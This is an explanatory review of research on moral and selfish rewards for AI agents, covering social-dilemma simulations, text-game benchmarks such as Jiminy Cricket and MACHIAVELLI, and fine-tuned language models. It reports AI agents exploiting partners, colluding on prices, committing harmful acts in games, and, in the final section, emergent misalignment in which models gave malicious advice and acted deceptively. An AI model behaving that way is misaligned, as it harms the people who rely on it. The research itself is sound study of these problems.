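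Testori then simulated a population over several generations with two main types of agent, one of which was selfish and inclined to take risks. The selfish risk-takers could harm the population when resources were plentiful but were helpful, and sometimes essential, in periods of hardship. Because these agents combined two traits, the result doesn't show that a population in trouble needs amoral members. Suppose a group needs ten units of food to survive, safe foraging brings in six, and a dangerous expedition brings in fifteen half the time. Someone has to take the risk, but a generous agent could do so just as well and would be more likely to share the food. Simulating all four combinations of selfish or generous and bold or cautious agents could show whether selfishness contributes anything.

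## Moral rewards and penalties for agents that learn by trial and error

Yoshida and Man's agents learned to share because a partner's hunger lowered their own reward. A designer can also write a moral standard into the reward without linking the agents' states.

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) recommend moral rewards as a middle way between writing rules by hand and letting a system infer morality from human behaviour. Hand-written rules are easy to inspect, but they can contradict one another, and nobody can foresee every situation they must cover. A system that infers morality adapts better, but it may find ways to score well without behaving morally. With a moral reward, the designer states the principle and the agent learns how to follow it, though the agent can still exploit a badly stated principle.

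### Moral theories as formulas

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares six agents that differ only in their reward. Two agents play each other for 10,000 rounds, and each sees only the pair of moves from the previous round. At first all their moves are random, and the share of random moves falls steadily to zero. Each agent counts a reward in the next round as worth 90% of an immediate one.

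In their Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent scores 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. In the table, *x* is the agent's own points and *y* is its partner's. The last two columns show the agent's reward when its partner cooperated in the previous round and cooperates again in this one.

| Agent | Reward in each round | If it defects | If it cooperates |
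|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | *x* | 4 | 3 |
| **Utilitarian** | *x* + *y* | 5 | 6 |
| **Deontological** | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **Equality** | 1 − (difference between *x* and *y*)/(*x* + *y*) | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Mixed** | Half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating | 0.2 | 1 |

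Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, and deontologists judge them by whether they follow a duty or rule. The last three agents represent virtue ethics, which concerns character traits such as fairness and care. Only the selfish agent gains by defecting here.

The deontological agent's duty depends on its partner's previous move. It loses 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, even if that partner also defects this time, but it loses nothing for exploiting a partner that defected last time and now cooperates.

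All six agents use the same learning method, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean. But people who care about others usually care about themselves too, while the moral agents get no separate reward for their own points, because a moral reward replaces the game's points. The deontological and kindness agents' rewards don't depend on how many points they get, and the utilitarian agent's own points count only as part of the total.

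### What the pairs learned

Tennant and colleagues also used two games with different temptations. The Volunteer's Dilemma is another name for Chicken, the game with the two drivers. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or chase a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, so the only reason to defect is distrust. In each unequal pair below, the first number is the defector's.

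| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| **One defects** | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Both defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The researchers ran each pairing 100 times and recorded the moves at the end of training. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents behaved alike and appear in the next table as "cooperative agents".

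| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two selfish agents** | Both defect | Both cooperate in 21% of runs | Both defect in 36% |
| **Selfish and equality agents** | Both defect in 100% | Both cooperate in 34% | Both cooperate in 45%, both defect in 42% |
| **Selfish and cooperative agents** | Selfish agent exploits the other in 100% | Selfish agent exploits the other in 56–57%, both cooperate in over 40% | Both cooperate in over 55%, selfish agent exploits the other in up to 43% |
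| **Two equality agents** | Both defect in 50% | Both defect in 40% | Both defect in 48% |
| **Two cooperative agents** | Both cooperate in 100% | Both cooperate in 100% | Both cooperate in 100% |

The selfish agent thus exploited all four cooperative agents, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it did so every time. The equality agent avoided being exploited by defecting against the selfish agent. But it also exploited the cooperative agents in 15 to 20% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and 13% of runs of the Stag Hunt.

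The utilitarian and kindness agents let others exploit them because their rewards favor cooperating whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always adds one point to the two players' total, which the utilitarian agent tries to maximize, and the kindness agent gets a reward of 5 each time it cooperates.

The deontological agent's losses are more puzzling, because its norm allows it to defect against a defector. After a partner defects, it gets 0 for either move. All its estimates start at zero and it is never penalized for cooperating, so its estimates for the two moves stay exactly equal in that situation. Its constant cooperation with a selfish agent therefore seems to come from how the program breaks ties. If the program had broken them the other way, the agent would have defended itself while following the same norm.

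One could also get such an agent by adding the deontological penalty to the game's points instead of replacing the points with it. After its partner cooperates, the agent would get 4 − 5 = −1 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. After its partner defects, defecting would carry no penalty and bring one point more than cooperating. The agent would behave much like Tit-for-Tat, so a selfish partner that discounts rewards at this rate would do best to cooperate with it. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing selfish and moral objectives as a next step.

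The selfish agent's better behaviour in the other two games may be partly due to chance during training. Against a constant cooperator, it would do best to defect every time in the Volunteer's Dilemma and to cooperate every time in the Stag Hunt, but it did neither reliably. At the start, when its partner moves at random, both moves earn 3 points on average in either game, so the agent can come to prefer either one by chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a random partner earns 3 points on average and cooperating earns only 2, so the agent learns to defect from the beginning.

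The equality agent has a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a random partner, both moves give it the same average reward of 0.7. Tennant and colleagues found that with longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate fully. The occasional exploitation therefore comes more from unfinished learning than from a flaw in valuing equality. The mixed agent behaved just like the kindness agent unless equality had a very high weight, which made it more defensive.

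The researchers judged each pairing by its total points, the equality of the two scores, and the worse-off agent's points. Any pair of cooperative agents did best on all three measures. The equality agent did worse than they did, even on equality. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma counts toward these measures as follows.

| Outcome | Total | Equality | Worse-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 6 | 1 | 3 |
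| **One exploits the other** | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Both defect** | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The measures give different results when one agent exploits another. Replacing one of two selfish agents with a utilitarian raises the total from 4 to 5 points, so a designer who looked only at the total would consider this an improvement, even though the utilitarian gets only 1 point.

The choice of game affects language-model agents too. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. This may be because the public goods game allows partial contributions, which count as partly moral.

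### Populations with antisocial agents

The agents in these pairs could not leave a bad partner. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose whom to play. They used the selfish agent, four of the moral ones (leaving out the mixed agent), and four antisocial counterparts:

- The anti-utilitarian gets the negative of the two players' total points.
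- The malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time.
- The inequality agent gets a larger reward the more unequal the two scores are.
- The aggressive agent gets 5 for defecting against anyone.

These agents are immoral in the sense used for simulations, though the label fits the inequality agent badly. The Prisoner's Dilemma in this study gives each player 4, 3, 1 or 0 points, so the inequality agent gets its full reward whenever one player exploits the other, even if the agent itself is exploited.

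There were nine populations, one for each type of agent. Each had sixteen agents, eight of that type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' latest moves, picked a partner and played one game. The results are averages over 20 runs.

Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, when most agents were utilitarian or kindness agents, and lowest when most were anti-utilitarian. With a deontological majority, it settled at about 60%, even though the deontological agents cooperated almost all the time. This was because they tended to pick anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then exploited them.

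Tennant and colleagues trace this self-sabotage to the reward. A deontological agent gets nothing for keeping its norm and loses 5 for breaking it. It can break the norm only by defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, so the safest choice is a partner that has just defected. Even an agent that has learned never to defect against cooperators still makes occasional random moves, which can trigger the penalty only with a cooperator. A small reward for mutual cooperation might remove the incentive to choose defectors.

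In general, moral agents earned fewer game points than selfish and antisocial ones, and the deontological agents earned the fewest. However, the deontological agents often scored very well by their own moral standard, particularly when they played with other deontological agents.

Selfish agents mostly defected, and the other agents did not shun them for it. Selfish agents cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, in the population with an equality majority. An equality agent gets its full reward by matching its partner's move, and it sees what that partner did last, so it may tend to respond to cooperation with cooperation. That would give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. With a utilitarian majority, selfish agents cooperated only 10% of the time, presumably because utilitarians cooperate with defectors anyway.

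Letting agents choose their partners can also produce cooperation without any moral reward. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation in which purely selfish learners came to cooperate because they had to do so to be chosen. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that two rules for choosing partners push learning agents toward cooperation, provided that the population is varied enough. If every agent behaves alike, there is no better partner to choose. Agents in this model tend to end up either always cooperating or always defecting, so the rules do not guarantee a cooperative population.

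### Tasks that reward wrongdoing

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moral agents lose points because others take advantage of them. An agent working alone can also lose by being moral if its task requires doing something wrong. Rawal's (2019) master's thesis, *Top-down approach to compare the moral theories of Deontology and Utilitarianism*, gives a simple example using the arcade game Pac-Man.

Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while avoiding a ghost. In Rawal's version, it needs 370 points to clear the level, but all the dots are worth only 170. It can get the other 200 by rescuing a fruit before the ghost reaches it, or by killing the ghost after eating a large dot. If the ghost gets the fruit first, Pac-Man loses unless it kills the ghost.

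The deontological Pac-Man never kills, so it sometimes fails the level. The utilitarian one adds up happiness and pain. Once the fruit is gone, its total is +270 if it kills the ghost and −1,270 if it spares it, so it kills. If it has rescued the fruit, an unnecessary killing would lower its total from +1,270 to +1,070, so it spares the ghost. The amoral Pac-Man kills a vulnerable ghost that happens to get in its way.

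Much of this depends on the numbers Rawal chose. Clearing the level counts as +870, failing as −870 and killing as only −200. In the hard case, the utilitarian would spare the ghost only if the penalty for killing it were more than 1,740 points. The amoral Pac-Man also isn't a full egoist, because it follows rules only for eating dots and avoiding danger, even though the fruit and the ghost are each worth 200 points. None of the three agents learns. Rawal reports no statistics or number of runs, so the thesis illustrates what the rules imply but doesn't measure a difference between moral and amoral agents.

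### Jiminy Cricket

Learning agents could commit a much wider range of wrongs in Jiminy Cricket, a test built from 25 text adventures by the games company Infocom (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*). In these games, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open door", and earns points for solving puzzles.

Annotators spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' code and marking every morally relevant event. They graded wrongs from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. An act counted as wrong if it had a bad aspect, even if something else might justify it. Immoral actions made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert playthroughs.

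The amoral player, called CALM, uses the small language model GPT-2 to suggest commands. A second network learns how many points each command is likely to bring. The moral player is identical, except that another language model judges whether each command is immoral. If the immorality score passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the command's estimated value *Q*,

*Q*′ = *Q* − 10.

Suppose stealing a jewel has an estimated value of 3 and opening a door has a value of 1. The amoral player steals the jewel. The moral player opens the door, because a penalty of 10 lowers the value of theft to −7. The penalty is large enough to effectively ban any action the judge recognises as wrong.

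Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after an immoral action, and tested both methods with the annotators' labels instead of the judging model. The first column of figures is the total of the grades given to wrongs the player did to others in an episode, and the second is the share of the remaining points the player earned.

| Player | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
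| Points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, model as judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Value penalty, model as judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, annotators' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Value penalty, annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the model as judge, the value penalty reduced immorality by 39% and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games, while completion barely fell. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its own figures. The value penalty also reduced wrongdoing throughout training, whereas an agent trained with a reward penalty can learn that murder is bad only after committing one. However, the two penalties differ twentyfold in size, so comparing them doesn't show how much the point at which the penalty is applied matters.

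The weak point was the judge, which got only 63.4% of questions right on a hard test of everyday morality. Its input was the command without the scene, so it could not distinguish picking up one's own coat from stealing someone else's when the command was "take the coat". A reward penalty can take account of what actually happened, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two.

They conclude that an artificial conscience need not sacrifice performance. The evidence is thin, because both players earned less than 4% of the available points. A player stuck near the start of a puzzle rarely reaches the scenes where progress requires a theft or a killing. The experts' routes avoided most unnecessary wrongs but still had by far the highest immorality total, and a player that refused every wrong could not follow such a route to the end.

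### A moral, an immoral and an amoral detective

Lubbers's bachelor's thesis used one of these games, the murder mystery *Suspect*, to compare all three kinds of player. In Lubbers (2023), *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, the reward is

α × progress + β × morality.

The amoral player has α = 1 and β = 0. The moral player gives morality a very large positive weight, and the immoral player gives it a very large negative one. Two other players ignore progress, one seeking only moral acts and the other only immoral ones. The morality scores cover five dimensions, including care and fairness.

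The amoral player completed about 7% of the game. Players with a moderate weight on morality completed at most 3%, and most of those with extreme weights got stuck in loops. Lubbers explains that an immoral act, such as hitting oneself, is available in almost any situation, so a player rewarded for immorality can repeat it forever. A player rewarded for good deeds can get stuck in the same way. The Jiminy Cricket penalty avoids this problem because a player gains nothing by repeating a harmless act.

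These results come from only one or two runs of 10,000 training steps per player. On the same game, Hendrycks and colleagues found a smaller gap, with the amoral player completing 5.06% and the moral one 4.11%. Lubbers also reports that a player's completion could vary by chance. The thesis makes it plausible that extreme moral weights can paralyse a learner, but it gives little evidence of how much moderate ones usually reduce completion.

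### MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger test in which the player picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands. It contains 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*). Labels on the scenes record ethical violations such as deception, stealing and killing, how much power the player gains, and how often the player reduces other characters' well-being.

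Mujtaba and colleagues compared players on ten of the games. The amoral player learned from points alone. A moral player from the 2023 work had the same design but an added "artificial conscience", which lowered the value of actions it judged harmful during training, much as in Jiminy Cricket. Mujtaba and colleagues instead left the trained amoral player unchanged and steered its choices afterwards. They blended its probability of taking each action with one from a program trained to recognise a particular kind of wrong,

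(1 − α) × player's probability + α × classifier's probability.

At α = 0 the player acts as before, and at α = 1 the classifier alone determines its actions. The harm figures below are scaled so that a player that moves at random scores 100. The figures for the steered players are averages over versions that each targeted a different attribute.

| Player | Points | Violations | Power | Harm to well-being |
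|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |

The player that sought only points did considerably more harm than one that chose at random. It was not rewarded for harm as such, but the stories evidently gave points for harmful actions. Part of the difference could also come from the point-seeking player getting further into a story and meeting more opportunities for wrongdoing, since the harm scores count violations over a whole playthrough.

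The conscience removed about nine tenths of the violations above the random level, while the player lost only about a ninth of the points it had gained over random play. Steering at α = 0.5 removed slightly more violations, but the player lost about four fifths of those points. Mujtaba and colleagues call their method's alignment superior, and it doesn't require retraining, but at this setting the player scored little better than chance, so it had mostly stopped doing its task.

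Steering worked better when it targeted a single kind of wrong. At α = 1, targeting killing lowered it from 162 to 50. The same method can also push a player toward an attribute, so a designer could use it to make an immoral agent. The classifiers were right about 89% of the time on average, but even a player that used the correct labels committed violations at 82% of a random player's level. Some stories may offer no innocent option, and avoiding one kind of wrong can lead to another.

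### Newer language models in the same stories

The players in Jiminy Cricket and the trained players in MACHIAVELLI date from a time when a program needed long training on a game to make any progress. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had large language models play the same 25 Infocom games without such training. The models could issue up to 500 commands per game and return to any earlier point. In one version, they also received the official hint booklets. Progress is the share of essential steps the model completed, and harm is the sum of its graded wrongs, averaged over the games.

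| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but their figures test the trade-off better than the 2021 ones because the models got much further. Harm did not consistently rise with progress. Grok 4 and o3 progressed about equally far, yet Grok 4 did far more harm. With hints, o3 nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did considerably more harm. A fair amount of the harm was therefore unnecessary for the progress the models made. Phan and colleagues ran each model only once per version, so small differences may be due to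 chance.

The Center for AI Safety, which developed TextQuests, later included the TextQuests harm score and MACHIAVELLI in a public dashboard of leading models. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then new, was the safest model on the dashboard, with an average risk score of 33.6. That average also covers resistance to misuse, overconfidence and lying under pressure, so it doesn't show how the model behaved in the stories.

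These scores come from finished products that differ in size, training data and safety training. Grok 4 and o3 are not a matched pair like the two players in Jiminy Cricket, so their harm scores cannot show which part of their training made the difference.

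## Language models trained to be self-interested or moral

Researchers can fine-tune copies of a single language model to make a matched pair of agents. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples, which adjusts the numerical weights that determine its answers. If two identical copies get different examples, later differences between them come from the fine-tuning and not from the model's size or history.

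In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as *homo economicus*, an agent that values only its own payoff. They trained another to act as *homo moralis*, a type of agent that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull defined in 2013.

### What if the other agent did the same?

Homo moralis values its own payoff too, but it also considers what it would get if the other agent acted as it does. Its utility is

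(1 − κ) × (payoff given what the other does) + κ × (payoff if the other did the same),

where κ is the weight of the moral part. At κ = 0, the formula describes homo economicus. The moral part is a numerical version of Kant's question about whether one could will a principle as a law for everyone. Unlike the empathic agents of Albarracin and colleagues, homo moralis gives no weight to the other agent's points.

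When both agents choose at the same time and the points are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two moves are worth the following.

| Other agent | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ | κ > 1/2 |
| **Defects** | 0(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3κ | 1(1 − κ) + κ = 1 | κ > 1/3 |

As with the empathic agents, the threshold is lower against a defector, because cooperating then sacrifices less payoff. With κ between 1/3 and 1/2, homo moralis therefore cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, the reverse of Tit-for-Tat. It is a moral agent if universalisability counts as a moral consideration, but it considers only its own payoff.

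### Four hundred worked examples

Lu and colleagues used a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. The agent doesn't know which role it will get, so it decides whether to cooperate as first player, whether to return cooperation, and whether to cooperate after a defection. It expects 33% of others to cooperate as first player, 28% to return cooperation and 11% to cooperate after a defection, which were the average guesses of people in an earlier experiment.

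The moral agent's κ is 0.5. With the usual points, three of the eight possible strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both used it | Value to homo moralis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.88 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Cooperate first, never return cooperation | 1.58 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the other player | 1.25 | 3.00 | 2.13 |

Homo economicus looks only at the expected payoff and always defects. Homo moralis prefers the last strategy, which resembles Tit-for-Tat.

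Each agent's training set contained 400 such games, with payoffs between 0 and 100. Each example stated the agent's goal, described the game, and gave an answer that worked through the calculation and ended with the three decisions. In 320 of the examples, the right strategy differed from those that other types of agent, such as pure altruists, would have chosen. Selecting for this difference made the examples more distinctive but also made some answers much more common than others.

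### The economic games

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on six versions of the training game and on two games new to them. In the trust game, one player can invest, and the other can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player offers an equal or an unequal split of 100 points, and the other can refuse an unequal split, leaving each player with 10 points. Each agent played every version 50 times. The researchers instructed all of the agents to maximise their own points. The table also shows the results for 112 people and for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model without this training.

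| Choice | People | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Cooperates after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Returns part of the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
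| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

The agent trained to be selfish never returned cooperation, whereas GPT-4o without this training almost always did, even when Lu and colleagues instructed it to be selfish.

It is less clear whether the selfish agent acquired a disposition to seek its own payoff or just a habit of giving certain answers. Games in which the self-interested choice differs from the usual training answer can distinguish the two. In all six versions of the training game, the selfish agent cooperated first and defected in reply to either move. According to the formula used in its training, cooperating first was the better move in only one of them. Lu and colleagues suggest that the filter caused the agent to cooperate first by favouring games in which a selfish agent should do so. A model that had only memorised the most common answer would have made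 the same choices.

The selfish agent also departed from pure self-interest in the new games. It returned the proceeds of an investment 55% of the time, which a purely selfish player would never do. It also refused every offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. Lu and colleagues describe its behaviour as mostly payoff-maximising, but o3-mini, which was not trained to be selfish, came much closer to homo economicus.

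The moral agent's choices are better evidence of a learned principle. In one version of the training game, T is 90, R is 45, P is 15 and S is 10. Two cooperators get 45 each, but if one player exploits the other, they average 50. An agent that chooses actions by what would happen if everyone took them should therefore not return cooperation here. The moral agent returned it only 32% of the time in this version, compared with 100% in the other five, a difference that a simple habit of cooperating would not explain.

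Another copy of the moral agent, which had no cues about its identity, always defected first in this version of the game, then exploited cooperators and cooperated with defectors. Under the formula, this seemingly bizarre strategy scores highest, at 39.91 against 39.89 for the next best. A general idea of niceness seems unlikely to have led the model to it.

The moral agent followed the formula less closely elsewhere. In two versions of the trust game, returning the proceeds and keeping them have the same moral value, so the agent should keep them out of self-interest. It returned them 30% of the time in one version and 100% in the other. It also refused about half of the unequal splits, although Lu and colleagues say a Kantian would accept any offer.

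The test may have made the agents look worse than they were. Their training answers worked through the calculation before giving a decision, but the test limited replies to 20 characters, too few to write out that reasoning. This would favour habit over calculation.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a more general version of the formula to the agents' choices. The moral agent's κ was 0.41, close to the 0.5 in its examples and well above the untrained model's 0.05. The selfish agent's κ also rose, to 0.17, although κ was zero in its examples. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes the aim of this training as a systematic mapping from incentives, beliefs, roles and payoffs to actions. The moral agent learned part of this mapping, but the selfish agent's constant answers in the training game suggest that it learned much less. Training the selfish agent on unfiltered games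 would show whether the filter was the cause.

### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues next used dilemmas about self-driving cars from a 2016 experiment with people. In the first, a car must either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. All three models judged swerving to be the moral choice every time, as did about three quarters of people. Since the untrained model agreed with the other two, this dilemma gives no evidence of what the training changed.

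The second dilemma puts the agent in the car with a family member or a coworker, and there are 20 pedestrians. The agent rates from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy each kind of car. The table shows the average ratings.

| Car and fellow passenger | People | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 |
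| Saves the most lives, coworker | 36.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 46.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41.3 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Lu and colleagues take the selfish agent's drop from 87.5 to 20 as a sign of self-interest, because the agent has more at stake when a relative is on board. But the agent itself is on board in both cases, so a self-interested buyer should want the car that protects passengers, and the selfish agent had almost no interest in that car. Its answers also varied widely around the average of 20, with a standard deviation of 40, as they would if it answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest. With a relative in the car, it apparently refused to buy either kind most of the time.

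The moral agent's ratings hardly depended on who was in the car, which Lu and colleagues interpret as Kantian impartiality. However, the untrained model gave similar ratings, so the moral training may have had little effect here.

In the third test, two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products that cost $1 to make. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge $1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about $1.93. One set of instructions stressed protecting long-run profit, which encourages collusion, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that lower prices sell more. The table shows average prices in the last 20 of 300 rounds, over three runs.

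| Pair | Instructions that encourage collusion | Instructions that encourage competition |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two selfish agents | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two moral agents | $1.64 | $1.44 |

When a moral and a selfish agent competed, the moral one charged slightly more under both sets of instructions. Lu and colleagues call the moral pair's low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. Low prices are good for customers, but the homo moralis formula doesn't take customers into account. A firm that chose the price that would earn it the most if its rival charged the same would choose the monopoly price. With κ at 0.5, two firms that followed the formula would settle at about $1.71. The moral agents charged less than that under both sets of instructions, and less than the competitive price under one of them. Their prices do not follow from the principle in the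 examples, but may reflect something that GPT-4o already associated with moral conduct, such as fairness to customers.

On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 0.22 to 0.84. The fine-tuned model still fully answered 96% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, so it was not simply refusing everything. It also had the best bias score among the models compared, and its factual accuracy barely changed. But Lu and colleagues report these results for a single "fine-tuned model" without specifying whether it was the moral or the selfish one. The results therefore suggest that training on these games need not make a model less safe, but they cannot show that moral training is safer than selfish training.

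### Training by reward

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 with rewards instead of worked examples. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player scored 4, 3, 1 or 0 points each round. It read a table of the points and the moves from the last round, then replied "action1" to cooperate or "action2" to defect.

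The copies differed only in their reward. Three had the selfish, utilitarian and deontological rewards from the researchers' earlier simulations, except that the deontological penalty for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated was 3 instead of 5. A fourth copy got its own points minus this penalty. All four lost 6 for any reply other than the two permitted ones. Every copy received the same prompt to choose the move that would achieve the highest possible score, so the moral copies had to learn to act against their written instructions.

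Each copy trained for 1,000 episodes against Tit-for-Tat. The selfish copy learned to defect nearly all the time, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1. It was short-sighted, like many egoists in earlier simulations. The utilitarian and deontological copies learned to cooperate. The fourth copy cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against cooperators, which is roughly how Tit-for-Tat plays.

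Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a model can unlearn selfishness. They rewarded some copies for the points they scored in the first 500 episodes and for moral conduct in the next 500. These copies became more cooperative, though less so than copies rewarded for moral conduct throughout. The reverse experiment, with moral rewards first and selfish ones second, would show whether moral training is just as easy to undo.

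The researchers tested whether the training transferred by having the copies play four other games against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions relabeled "action3" and "action4". The deontological copy almost never defected when its opponent had just cooperated and mostly defected when its opponent had just defected, so it seemed to apply its norm in all the games.

The utilitarian copy did much worse in a game where each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. Against a random opponent, defecting produces an average combined score of 4 points, and cooperating only 1. The utilitarian copy still cooperated almost every time. It had learned to cooperate, which maximised the combined score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than to choose whichever move maximised the combined score in a given game.

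The norm also fits this game badly. Defecting is the helpful move here, so refusing to defect against cooperators protects nobody. A model can therefore successfully transfer a rule to a situation where the rule no longer serves its moral purpose.

Further tests changed details that should have made no difference. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish copy kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation, and so appeared very moral. The moral copies appeared worse for the same reason. With new labels, reversing both the rows and the columns of the table also made the selfish copy look more cooperative than the moral ones. Reversing only the rows or only the columns had little effect. The copies had evidently learned strategies that depended partly on particular words and positions.

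The strategies carried over reasonably well when the prompt described the points in sentences instead of a table. They were much weaker in an everyday version with no points, where the model could clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone. Choices there were closer to random, although each copy still tended to choose as it had been trained to.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that both studies stay largely within games, and that Tennant and colleagues' test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model generalised. The tests with swapped labels and reversed tables strengthen this objection. *MoralReason* also faults both studies for training outputs and neglecting reasoning. This criticism is fair to Tennant and colleagues, whose model gives no explanations, but less so to Lu and colleagues, whose examples spell out every step.

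*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to tasks that differ much more from the training. A model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The words and layout of a payoff table could hardly explain this, so it is stronger evidence of a general change.

The change occurred only when the training used repeated public goods games and the complexity of the environment suited the model's abilities. Two-player games of reciprocity did not work, possibly because an agent can succeed in them by learning how to respond to one partner's last move, whereas contributing to a common pot requires a more general willingness to give something up for others.

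The model might also take fewer harmful actions because it had become more passive, as happened to the players that Mujtaba and colleagues steered away from wrongdoing. Comparing progress on the tasks would help to rule this out. A control model that played the same games for its own points would also help, since any training on games might change how a model acts.

### Broadly immoral models from narrow training

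Bad behaviour learned in one task can transfer to others. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for users who had not asked for it, also misbehaved in unrelated ways. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model in the original study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how often the model misbehaved in general.

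Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user wanted it for a security course. The flaws in the code alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment. It seems to depend on whether the examples imply that the writer is helping a student or harming someone who trusts them.

These models are closer to immoral agents than to amoral ones, because they gave malicious advice when nothing in the test questions rewarded it. An amoral model would have no reason to give such advice unless its task rewarded it.

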